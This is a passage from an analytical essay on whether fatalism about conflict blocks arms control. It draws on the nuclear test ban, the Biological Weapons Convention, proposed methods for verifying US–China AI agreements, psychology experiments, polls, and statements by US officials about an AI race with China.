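In "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a test of the theory that a state can reduce hostility by making a small concession on its own and inviting its rival to match it. In the theory, a series of matched concessions can then make serious bargaining possible. Etzioni described several such exchanges. For example, the Soviet Union stopped objecting to sending United Nations observers to Yemen, and the United States stopped objecting to full recognition of the Hungarian delegation at the United Nations. Khrushchev announced an end to the production of strategic bombers.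 In the autumn Kennedy approved a sale of wheat to the Soviet Union.

Most of these concessions gave up little. Both countries had completed large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, and missiles were already replacing bombers. The speech cannot have caused the Moscow talks, which the governments had agreed to before Kennedy spoke. Khrushchev had other reasons to want a treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides the previous October, and he was in an open quarrel with China, which opposed the ban. Burr and Montford credit the speech and secret messages between the leaders with easing tensions. It is hard to say how much of that came from Kennedy's rejection of fatalism and how much from the practical offers that accompanied it.

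Until late spring Khrushchev had refused any treaty that did not ban underground tests. In July he accepted one, and on 5 August the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Each side could detect such tests with its own instruments, so the treaty needed no inspectors. The Joint Chiefs supported it on conditions that included continued underground testing and better American detection.

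The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Underground tests became routine, and the United States carried out most of its roughly 1,030 nuclear tests after 1963. The treaty did not cover underground tests, which were hard to verify, so neither side had to trust the other about them.

### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, bans all development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American programme to develop them in 1969. The Convention has no verification system or inspectors, and a state that suspects a breach can complain only to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

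Western governments accepted this partly because they thought biological weapons had little military value, and partly because they could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Moscow opposed inspections. Inspections would have been difficult anyway, since a vaccine factory can look much like a weapons factory.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation with a civilian cover that was set up after the signing. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the United States suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior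 Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

American distrust would therefore have been correct, but it could not have replaced a means of checking. What Soviet officials believed is less clear. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had a secret programme. He visited American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one. He later recalled that his superiors still wanted a report claiming that one existed. He left for the United States in 1992.

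American deception may have strengthened the Soviet belief that the United States was cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing American biological programme. He suggested that the reports might have encouraged the Soviet programme. But that programme was much older than the Convention, and the people who ran it had careers to protect. They may have believed the Americans were cheating, or found it a convenient excuse, or both.

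If the belief was sincere, inspections could have reduced cheating by showing Soviet officials that the Americans had stopped. Alibek changed his mind after visiting laboratories. But his superiors' reaction suggests that evidence would not have been enough for people who wanted the programme to continue.

Governments later spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system for the Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put American defence and business secrets at risk. The first argument resembles fatalism about verification, but it was also a reasonable technical worry. The fear for secrets would have been a reason to refuse even if inspections had reliably caught cheats.

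### What an AI treaty would need to check

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit how many calculations developers may use to train an AI system. Because the two countries do not trust each other, the coalition would track AI chips to check that everyone complied.

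*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), identifies two questions that inspectors would have to answer. The first is whether a country's declared computing is what the country claims it is. A country might declare that a data centre only runs finished models for customers while secretly training a new one there. The second is whether the country has undeclared computing, either in a hidden data centre or in unaccounted-for chips at a declared one.

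Chips are the easiest thing to control because they are physical objects, whereas data and software are easy to copy. Researchers have proposed several ways to find out what the chips are doing:

| Method | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, staff interviews and spying | Hidden sites and false declarations | Available now, but nobody knows how reliable it would be |
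| Power meters | Training disguised as ordinary use | Research results; could be added to existing data centres |
| Devices that record network traffic | Work that does not match the declaration | Early designs and pilots; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Re-running samples of the work | False claims about a model or its training | Pilots; needs computers that both sides trust |
| Security features inside chips | What code a chip ran | Some exist; new ones would take years |
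| Cryptographic proofs | Whether a computation followed the rules | Small-scale measurements; expensive to produce |

Power meters can detect most large training runs because thousands of chips calculate at the same time, exchange results and start again, so their electricity use rises and falls in a regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a meter outside the chips could pick out this pattern even when the operator used various tricks to hide it. Over a long training run, the method caught most offenders within a day. It was less effective when the operator kept changing the amount of real work in each step.

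Recording network traffic is at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would sit on the link between a data centre and the outside world and record the traffic. Cryptographic proofs could give stronger assurance, because they let an operator prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data. But *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists seven problems that researchers must solve before such proofs are practical for AI, and its measurements of training covered only small-scale cases.

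Harack and colleagues describe a way to combine several of these tools without revealing secrets:

1. Equipment in the data centre makes a short digital fingerprint of the code and data that the chips use. The fingerprint does not reveal the contents.
2. The operator later sends the real code and data to a neutral data centre that both countries built and continue to monitor.
3. Computers there check that the material matches the fingerprint, so the operator cannot substitute something harmless.
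4. They run the agreed tests and report only whether the work complied.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install. New features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace much of the existing stock. Rules on AI weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years, since armies will not want rivals to examine their weapons.

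Researchers disagree somewhat about what states could do sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says many agreements are likely to be verifiable even if governments need them very soon. Baker and colleagues warn that cheats could probably get around the technical methods until much more research is done. The two views are compatible if early agreements are blunt. IFP, a think tank in Washington, wrote in August 2026 that governments wanting a reliable deal today would probably need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns. It is easier to check that a data centre is switched off than that it is doing only permitted research. So a complete halt may be verifiable even if officials who call AI agreements unverifiable are right about detailed limits.

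Secrecy may be a harder problem than detection. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance also reveals weaknesses. He adds that in AI, better software for analysing records would catch more cheating but also extract more secrets from them, so states might offer less access. The resulting uncertainty would give opponents of a deal a reason to demand more access.

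Practice inspections might help. Before the treaty banning chemical weapons, Britain held mock inspections at its own sensitive sites to learn whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (August 2026), Tom Milton recommends similar trials at British data centres.

### What governments and companies have spent

Milton estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million, and perhaps as little as £5 million, on technical research into verifying international AI agreements. He thinks about 15 engineers work on it full time. He runs Amodo, a British company that does this work, so he would benefit from more funding. IFP's count is higher, but even by optimistic measures it found barely 50 people in the field.

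£15 million is about $20 million. IFP reports that a single rack-scale AI system can cost more than $3 million, so all the money ever spent on this research would buy about six. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. At that rate, they spent $20 million in less than half an hour. Adjusted for inflation, Vela spent about a hundred times as much on seismology before 1970 as this field has received.

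Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot system the company is building, which records network traffic on a rack of AI chips and repeats some of the calculations to check them. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered British public grants of £100,000 to £3 million for related research on trust between AI agents, though this work is not meant for monitoring treaties.

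The shortage of money is consistent with fatalism, but it could have other causes. The field is only a few years old. IFP thinks the technology is too far from commercial use for industry to develop it alone, and no organisation is responsible for having it ready. Milton attributes the shortage to potential funders waiting for one another to go first. Doubts about the danger of AI could also explain it. Showing that fatalism was the cause would take evidence such as a budget memo that rejected the research on the grounds that China would break any agreement.

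Pessimism about today's verification tools has also led some people to ask for better ones. Amodei has said that the United States cannot simply slow down because it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with its rivals. He is claiming that no agreement can hold at present, which better verification could change. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. IFP has since proposed a military research programme modelled on Vela, and better intelligence on foreign data centres. A fatalist should be willing to fund the intelligence but not tools that inspectors could install only with China's permission. If Washington funds only the spying, that will be some evidence of fatalism, though secrecy could also explain it.

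### Agreements between states that do not trust each other

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a pact could work without trust. Washington and Beijing would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems doing much more of the research on their successors, or a sudden jump in the use of computing power. If these signs showed that dangerous abilities were arriving faster than safeguards, both countries would slow or stop particular kinds of work. They would not need to share values or agree on a limit on the speed of AI development. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and wants cheating to be likely enough to be caught, and the consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice.

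How likely is enough depends on the stakes. Let G be what a state gains by cheating unnoticed and L what it loses if caught. If p is the chance of being caught, complying is the better choice when

p > G/(G+L)

If the penalty for getting caught is four times the gain from cheating, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance must be above 90%. Wagman's argument is therefore strongest for limits that a state would gain little by breaking. It is much weaker if secretly building superintelligence would bring lasting dominance, particularly since no court could punish the United States or China. The main penalty would be the other side resuming its own work, which would deter cheating only if that side still had time to catch up.

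Daley considers a more modest bargain in which each country would declare its largest training runs in advance and allow some monitoring, but neither would have to stop. He thinks both might want this if they valued early warning and did not expect a small lead to last. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have no reason to join.

Chinese researchers have also argued for relying on evidence instead of trust. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, written at Tsinghua University, recommends tests that outsiders can repeat and records that reveal any tampering. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which Chinese and Western researchers published jointly in November, compares verification based on oversight, mathematical proof and monitoring of infrastructure. Their cooperation is encouraging, but none of the researchers can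 commit a government.

The least demanding proposal is for the United States to work with China to contain cyber incidents caused by AI, without trusting China or slowing its own development. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that the United States has an interest in doing this. Even someone certain that both countries will keep racing could accept it.

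Wagman's pact requires more, because an official must believe that China would sometimes hold back from cheating to avoid being caught. An official who doubts China's honesty can still believe this, but a fatalist cannot.

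## What experiments and surveys show about belief in conflict and support for restraint

Experiments can isolate the effect of fatalism, which in historical cases can rarely be separated from officials' other reasons for refusing limits. Many of the relevant experiments come from Israel, where psychologists have tested whether people become more willing to compromise when they think that enemies or conflicts can change.

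### Belief that conflicts can change

Halperin, Russell and colleagues (2011), in *Promoting the Middle East peace process by changing beliefs about group malleability*, surveyed 500 Israeli Jews. Those who thought that groups of people can change had warmer attitudes towards Palestinians, and those with warmer attitudes were more willing to compromise. The researchers then ran experiments with 76 Israeli Jews, 59 Palestinian citizens of Israel and 53 Palestinians in the West Bank. Some participants read that groups can change, and others read that groups stay the same. Neither text mentioned the other side in the conflict. In all three experiments, reading that groups can change improved attitudes towards the other side, and willingness to compromise rose with them.

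Simao and Brauer (2015) found a similar pattern. People who thought that groups cannot change felt more threatened when they dealt with members of other groups, and those who felt more threatened were more prejudiced. But the belief that groups cannot change is only loosely related to fatalism about war. An Israeli could think Palestinians capable of change and still expect the conflict to last forever.

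In *Hope in the Middle East*, Cohen-Chen, Halperin and colleagues (2014) measured something closer to fatalism by asking people whether conflicts themselves can change. Among 203 Jewish Israelis, the belief that violent conflicts can change correlated at 0.42 with hope for peace and at 0.37 with support for concessions, such as withdrawing to the 1967 borders with some exchanges of land. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) The researchers then gave 80 other people a fake news article reporting that a study of past conflicts had found either that conflicts often change greatly or that they do not.

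On a six-point scale, support for concessions averaged 3.79 among people who had read a hopeful article saying that conflicts change and 3.19 among those who had read a gloomy one. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average person in the first group was more willing to concede than about 68% of the second. That is a large effect for one short article, but the sample was small. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. There was no neutral article, so the hopeful version may have raised support or the gloomy one may have lowered it. Cohen-Chen (2015) later added a neutral comparison while the conflict was escalating, and again found that people who saw the world as changing were more hopeful and more willing to concede.

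Cohen-Chen and colleagues warn that the message "this can change" could backfire where the situation is less bad, because people might take it to mean "this can get worse". The warning may well apply to the United States and China, since they are not at war.

Other researchers tested how long the effect lasts by giving each of 508 Israelis a five-hour workshop on whether groups can change, on seeing the other side's perspective, or on coping with stress. Over the next six months, during frequent violence, people from the workshop on change continued to have better attitudes and were more willing to concede than people from the coping workshop.

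The largest set of later tests, reported in *Examining the impact of learning about a resolved conflict on attitudes* (Shulman, Reifen-Tagar and colleagues, 2025), had less encouraging results. Jewish Israelis watched a three-minute video about the Northern Ireland conflict and the agreement that ended it, while a comparison group watched a video about tourism in Belfast. The table gives the difference between the two groups on seven-point scales.

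| Date | People in the experiment | Belief that conflicts can change | Support for compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2021 | 178 | +0.60 | +0.57 |
| February 2022 | 440 | +0.48 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| May 2022 | 473 | +0.36 | +0.44 |
| August 2024 | 408 | +0.56 | +0.20 (not significant) |

The video changed the belief in all four experiments, but it reliably raised support for compromise in only two and never significantly raised hope. If the correlation between the belief and support in these samples were entirely causal, the video should have raised support by a little under 0.3 points on average. The actual average increase was about 0.3. Experiments of this size would miss an effect that small more often than not, so the two failures do not show that the belief has no effect. Most likely, the belief matters, but a modest change in it changes policy preferences only slightly.

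In two of the experiments, the video did not change the beliefs of right-wing participants, who were the least willing to compromise. The video was also less effective when the researchers announced the comparison with Israel in advance, in a blog post by a fictional rabbi or in a short introduction. Shulman and colleagues suggest that people may become defensive, or learn more from a comparison they draw themselves.

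The messenger can matter too. In *Instilling Hope for Peace During Intractable Conflicts*, Jewish Israelis became more hopeful after watching a Palestinian say that the conflict was solvable, whether the speaker was a militant or a peace activist. An article in which conflict experts said the same did not raise hope. An American who thinks China will never accept limits might be persuaded more by a Chinese official than by an American professor, but the experiment did not test decisions about arms.

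### Belief that war can be prevented

Cold War surveys about nuclear war are a closer parallel to AI policy than studies of existing conflicts are, because they asked Americans about a war that had not happened. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies. On average, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and people in Chicago at one in two. 77% of Americans supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, while the typical person opposed a unilateral one. These figures come from different surveys, but they suggest that many people thought war quite likely and still wanted mutual limits.

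The Chicago figure comes from the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw (1983), who distinguished people who act to prevent nuclear war, for instance by joining a campaign, from those who prepare to survive it. Campaigners tended to think that citizens could prevent a war, while survivalists tended to think that they could live through one. People equally sure of the danger could therefore respond in opposite ways, depending on what they thought their actions would achieve. However, a survey cannot show whether the belief or the action came first, because joining a peace campaign may make people more confident that it works.

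Fiske also describes a group whom other researchers had named "altruistic fatalists". They thought nuclear war was quite possible and could not be prevented, and that in the meantime they should work for the good of humanity. They reported little anxiety, while people who favoured disarmament reported the most worry and thought about the subject the most. Fatalists may therefore be comfortable with their belief, which would make it harder to change.

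Most Americans, however, did nothing about nuclear war beyond telling pollsters they supported a freeze. Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, attribute this to a sense that one person's actions make no difference, and argue that teaching people about the danger will achieve little unless they also feel they can do something about it. A dissertation from the period, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, found that watching *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack, had no effect on attitudes or behaviour. People who already felt they had some control over politics were more likely to watch it.

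This kind of helplessness differs from fatalism about policy. A voter can think that writing to a senator is pointless and still think two presidents could prevent a war. Officials have much more influence than voters, so they may not share the feeling.

### Striking first out of fear

Laboratory games measure behaviour rather than opinions. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, gave each of two players 1,500 yen and a button. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, took 1,000 yen away from the other player and left them unable to strike back. If neither pressed within 60 seconds, both kept all their money.

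Nearly half the players pressed the button when both players in a pair had one, but only 1 of 26 did when the other player had none. Almost nobody wanted to hurt a stranger who posed no threat, so fear must explain most of the strikes.

Under these payoffs, such fear can cause the attacks that justify it. Let r be the chance that the other player will strike, and suppose that when both try to strike, each is equally likely to be first. Waiting is then worth 1,500 − 1,000r yen and striking is worth 1,400 − 450r, so striking earns more if r is above about 18%. Nearly half the players struck, so those who feared an attack were right to, but mainly because so many others feared one too. Few players would have attacked if they had felt safe, which makes this close to Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy.

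*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated the game with 176 Japanese students, who started with 1,000 yen and lost only 500 if struck. By the same calculation, striking raised a student's expected earnings only if r was above one third. Only 19.3% of the students struck, so waiting would have earned them more on average. They struck members of their own group exactly as often as members of another group, though the groups were artificial, based on whether students preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Reducing the damage from a first strike seems to have made people less likely to strike, but different people played the two games, so something else may explain part of the drop.

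Abbink and de Haan (2014) studied a longer game in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*. Two players earned money over many rounds, and in any round either could wipe out the other's earnings and ability to strike. Abbink and de Haan found no sign of pure nastiness but a strong fear of it, and found that trust between players could reduce hostility. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) report in *Arms Races and Conflict* that fear led up to 80% of players to strike in that game.

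Abbink and colleagues then added an arms race. In each of 12 rounds, players could spend one Australian dollar on a "rocket", and only the player with more rockets could strike without also destroying themselves. Strikes became far more common when one player began half a rocket ahead, because the two could then never be equal. When players could not see each other's rockets, they struck much less but spent about as much on arms. Trade between the players also reduced strikes, but not necessarily the arms race. Measures that make war less likely may therefore not stop a race, which matters for AI because a fast race could be dangerous even if nobody attacks.

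*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang 2022) describes an experiment in which one player grew stronger between two rounds of bargaining, much as Russia did before 1914. The declining player attacked less often when the shift in power was smaller or when the rising player could make a binding promise, as Fearon's account of commitment problems predicts. Letting the players talk or meet repeatedly also reduced attacks.

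Fear does not always lead to a strike. *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) found that, in a version of the game played between groups, a potential threat made people intensely afraid and also hopeful but did not change how they behaved.

None of these games varied whether players thought an attack was inevitable. Most varied what an attack could do or who could launch one, and none gave players inspectors. Players also risked only small sums (1,000 yen was worth about $9). The games are good evidence that people who want no conflict can attack each other out of fear, but they can't show how often governments do so.

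### Messages about an AI race

An early experiment on AI dates from 2018, more than four years before the release of GPT-4. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Center for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, and published the results the following year. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes, everyone first read that leading analysts thought an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read nothing more, and the others read one of three short news articles:

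- One quoted a National Security Council official and argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- A third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said whether they agreed with two policies. The first was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was to work hard to cooperate with China, for instance on common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

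Only the Musk article changed opinions significantly. It reduced agreement with more military investment by 27% but did not significantly increase support for cooperation. The article was pessimistic but not fatalistic, so this result fits the idea that warning people that war will come unless we act makes them less willing to race.

Oddly, the Hawking article carried the same warning but had no clear effect. Only one of the experiment's six comparisons (three articles for each of two policies) showed an effect, so the 27% figure needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The experiment also cannot measure the effect of the race narrative itself, because even the people who read no article had just heard that a race was beginning. That may be why the call to stay ahead of China changed so little.

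Answers to the two policy questions were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so people who supported cooperation were about as likely as others to want more military AI. People who had read the Musk article were more likely to treat the two as alternatives. GovAI also asked how likely the two countries were to cooperate on particular AI problems, and the average estimates ranged from 40% for preventing intrusive surveillance to 48% for making AI systems act in line with human values. Most Americans in 2018 do not seem to have thought cooperation was impossible.

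### Polls on AI, China and safety

Later polls have asked Americans about AI and China in several ways:

- RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) covers 2,000 adults whom RAND surveyed in spring 2025, using its own income and philanthropic gifts.
- Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) covers 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026.
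- Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research, where he works.
- AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June by the institute, which favours regulation.
- America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, published an undated poll on the same subject.

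| Poll | Question, in short | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | How important is it, from 0 to 10, that the US leads the world in AI? | 72% chose 6 or more |
| Pew Research Center | How important is it that the US leads the world in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| Swartz | Would you want stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead? | A majority would |
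| AI Policy Institute | Should the most advanced AI have mandatory safety standards or no regulation? | 78% for standards, 8% for no regulation |
| America's New Majority Project | Should the US limit rapid AI development or allow it? | 66% to limit, 19% to allow |

Americans want both to win the race and to put safety first, so a politician could cite the first poll for one claim and the third for the other. In an earlier Change Research survey, from March 2025, majorities wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, and a majority also preferred stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive. A question that asks only about leadership doesn't measure what people would give up for it.

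The choice of answers also affects the results. The gap between RAND's 72% and Pew's 43% comes mostly from where the line is drawn between important and unimportant. In Pew's poll, 77% of respondents thought American leadership was at least somewhat important.

Support for restraint can also depend on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57% would ban a local data centre if the only alternative had no AI rules, but 38% would if the alternative included safety rules. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. Those questions mentioned drawbacks such as slower innovation, but the reported results do not include a choice between safety and losing to China, so they do not test the race argument. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes another poll in which safeguards were more popular than American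 leadership. A coalition of creative organisations commissioned that poll, and AI threatens many of its members' jobs.

America's New Majority Project tested the race argument by asking people about AI development, having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, and then asking again. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points to 33%, and support for limits fell from 66% to 50%. Because the same people answered twice, some may have switched to the answer they thought the pollster wanted. A stronger test would have also asked a separate group twice without mentioning China. Still, the size of the change suggests that the argument persuades some people, though not most.

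In the same poll, 74% did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an agreement on AI. Since 66% had at first wanted to limit American development and the two figures add up to 140%, at least 40% of respondents must have held both views. After respondents considered China's possible lead, the overlap was still at least 24%. Many Americans therefore distrust China but want limits anyway, possibly because they fear AI itself. A government official who cites China as a reason to refuse all limits would be disagreeing with many voters who also distrust China.

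Fear of AI does not always produce support for restraint, however. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. People with more hawkish views on military force were more supportive of military AI, as the researchers expected, but so were people who saw AI as riskier, which they did not expect. The researchers suggest that some people in this second group may think a dangerous technology is one their country needs to have. The finding is a correlation and concerns armies' use of AI, not safety rules for companies. But it resembles the division among Americans who feared the hydrogen bomb in 1949, some of whom wanted to ban it and others to build it first.

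None of these polls measured belief in inevitable conflict, and most of the questions were about American rules rather than a treaty with China. People might answer quite differently about mutual limits, as they did about the nuclear freeze.

### Testing fatalism directly, and testing it on officials

A fairly simple experiment could test the effect of fatalism directly. All participants would read the same gloomy forecast of a US–China war under current policy. Half would also read that limits on AI would make war less likely, and the other half would read that nothing would. Researchers could then ask separately about support for testing before release, spending on verification, a unilateral pause and a treaty. Any difference between the two groups' answers would come from fatalism, which should reduce support for the treaty much more than support for the tests.

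Ideally the participants would include officials. The people in the studies above were students, voters and other members of the public, not selected for a role in making policy. Officials have secret information, superiors to please and careers that may depend on seeming tough towards a rival. Sukhomlinov, the Russian war minister, may have talked about inevitable war for that last reason.

Results from the public may carry over to officials. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and ordinary people. He concluded that political scientists had exaggerated how differently the two groups make decisions. That would make the Israeli results a reasonable first guess about officials. But an official who has heard for years that China will never stop may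 be harder to move than someone who has just watched a three-minute video.

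## Who in AI policy says the race is inevitable, and how well the evidence supports them

American officials and company leaders often say that the United States must beat China at AI, which is a statement of what they want. It becomes fatalism only if they add that war will come, that China will race whatever anyone does, or that no agreement could hold, and few of them say any of these outright.

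### Wanting to win

Trump put the argument briefly on 13 September 2026, when a reporter in Ireland asked whether the AI industry should slow down. "Whoever wins AI wins," he replied. According to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he wanted to keep America's lead and thought winning would help deal with the technology's dangers. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that his AI adviser, David Sacks, defended light regulation the same weekend.

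Two months later, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails" on AI (quoted in jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong). Someone who thought China's conduct was fixed would have had little reason to seek guardrails with it.

Other members of the administration have talked about winning. In Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'*, Vice President JD Vance says that the United States is ahead and that staying ahead will be critical. *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, a Brookings podcast episode, opens with clips of two cabinet members. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to "keep that lead", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Someone could hold these goals and still think that the race was avoidable.

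Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). Anyone who wants to slow a rival must think that America can affect the rival's progress. Zuckerberg might still believe that nothing could change China's intentions, but the quotation is no evidence that he does.

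The people who talk about winning also disagree about what counts as winning. Transformer reports that Joe Biden's advisers came to fear that China would be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at nearly all intellectual work. Some of Trump's advisers don't expect AGI soon. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction", and Sacks has defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Coming second in a race for customers would mean lost sales but would not threaten a country's survival, so a government in that kind of race should find safety limits much easier to accept.

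### "War will come"

Hardly anyone prominent in AI policy claims that great power war is inevitable. The closest is *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), a widely read series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. It begins with Winston Churchill's line "The story of the human race is War", and warns that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". But Aschenbrenner did not treat war with China as certain, and hoped that a large American lead would prevent it.

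The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wrote in its *2024 Report to Congress* that Xi's growing personal power had "increased the risk of miscalculation and conflict", and that it had become unlikely that anyone could dissuade him from a dangerous course. The Commission put no number on the risk. Its view is pessimistic, but it is not a claim that conflict is inevitable, because a risk that has risen can also fall.

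Surveys suggest that many experts expect a great power war, but not that they think it is inevitable. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed more than 350 strategists and forecasters at the end of 2024. About 40% expected another world war by 2035, and about 65% thought China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities of the events, and an attack on Taiwan might not lead to a war between China and the United States. The figures are also two years old, and they do not show how many respondents thought a deal on AI could make war less likely.

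Suppose, however, there really were a 40% chance of war within ten years, or about 5% a year. In the earlier repeated-dealings example, the payoffs were 5, 3 and 2, and each state valued next year's payoff 5% less than this year's even without a war. Adding a 5% yearly chance of war lowers d to about 0.90. An agreement then survives a three-year delay in noticing cheating, where d³ is 0.74, but just fails at four years, where d⁴ is 0.66. With a 65% chance of war, or about 10% a year, an agreement would still survive a two-year delay. Both periods would be shorter if arming first determined who won the war. So even someone who takes the gloomier figure as the chance of a US–China war has a reason to accept limits that each side can monitor.

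### "China will race whatever we do"

This claim is more common, usually as an assumption or a question. The Commission's first recommendation in 2024 was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They defined AGI as AI that surpasses "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what most people in the field call superintelligence.

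Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, explained his reasoning in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (February 2025). He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any moment, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies for a warning. His worry has a precedent in the first Soviet atomic bomb, which came years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely.

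But evidence can't correct an assumption of this kind, because even if the agencies looked for a Chinese crash programme and found none, Kuiken's rule would still be to act as though there might be one. The rule also covers only how far China has got, not how it would respond to an offer of mutual limits, and the recommendation doesn't mention such an offer. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. His preference about who owns AGI doesn't address the danger that nobody could control it.

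Vance was less certain. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Sacks came closer to fatalism in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model. He complained that Biden's order on AI had burdened American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". He clearly expected that China would not, but he was talking about a rule that bound only Americans, not about what China would do under a rule that bound both countries.

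Several researchers doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, concluded in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, add that today's competition lacks the secrecy and strict control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race.

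Transformer sets out much of the evidence about China's goals. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through ordinary industries to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In its five-year plan, released in March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The country's economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which are useful to everyone and are not something a country can win. The government has also made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would probably require. In *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, a May 2026 episode of Interesting Times with Ross Douthat, Kyle Chan of Brookings said that it is hard to call the competition a race when the United States and China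 have such different goals.

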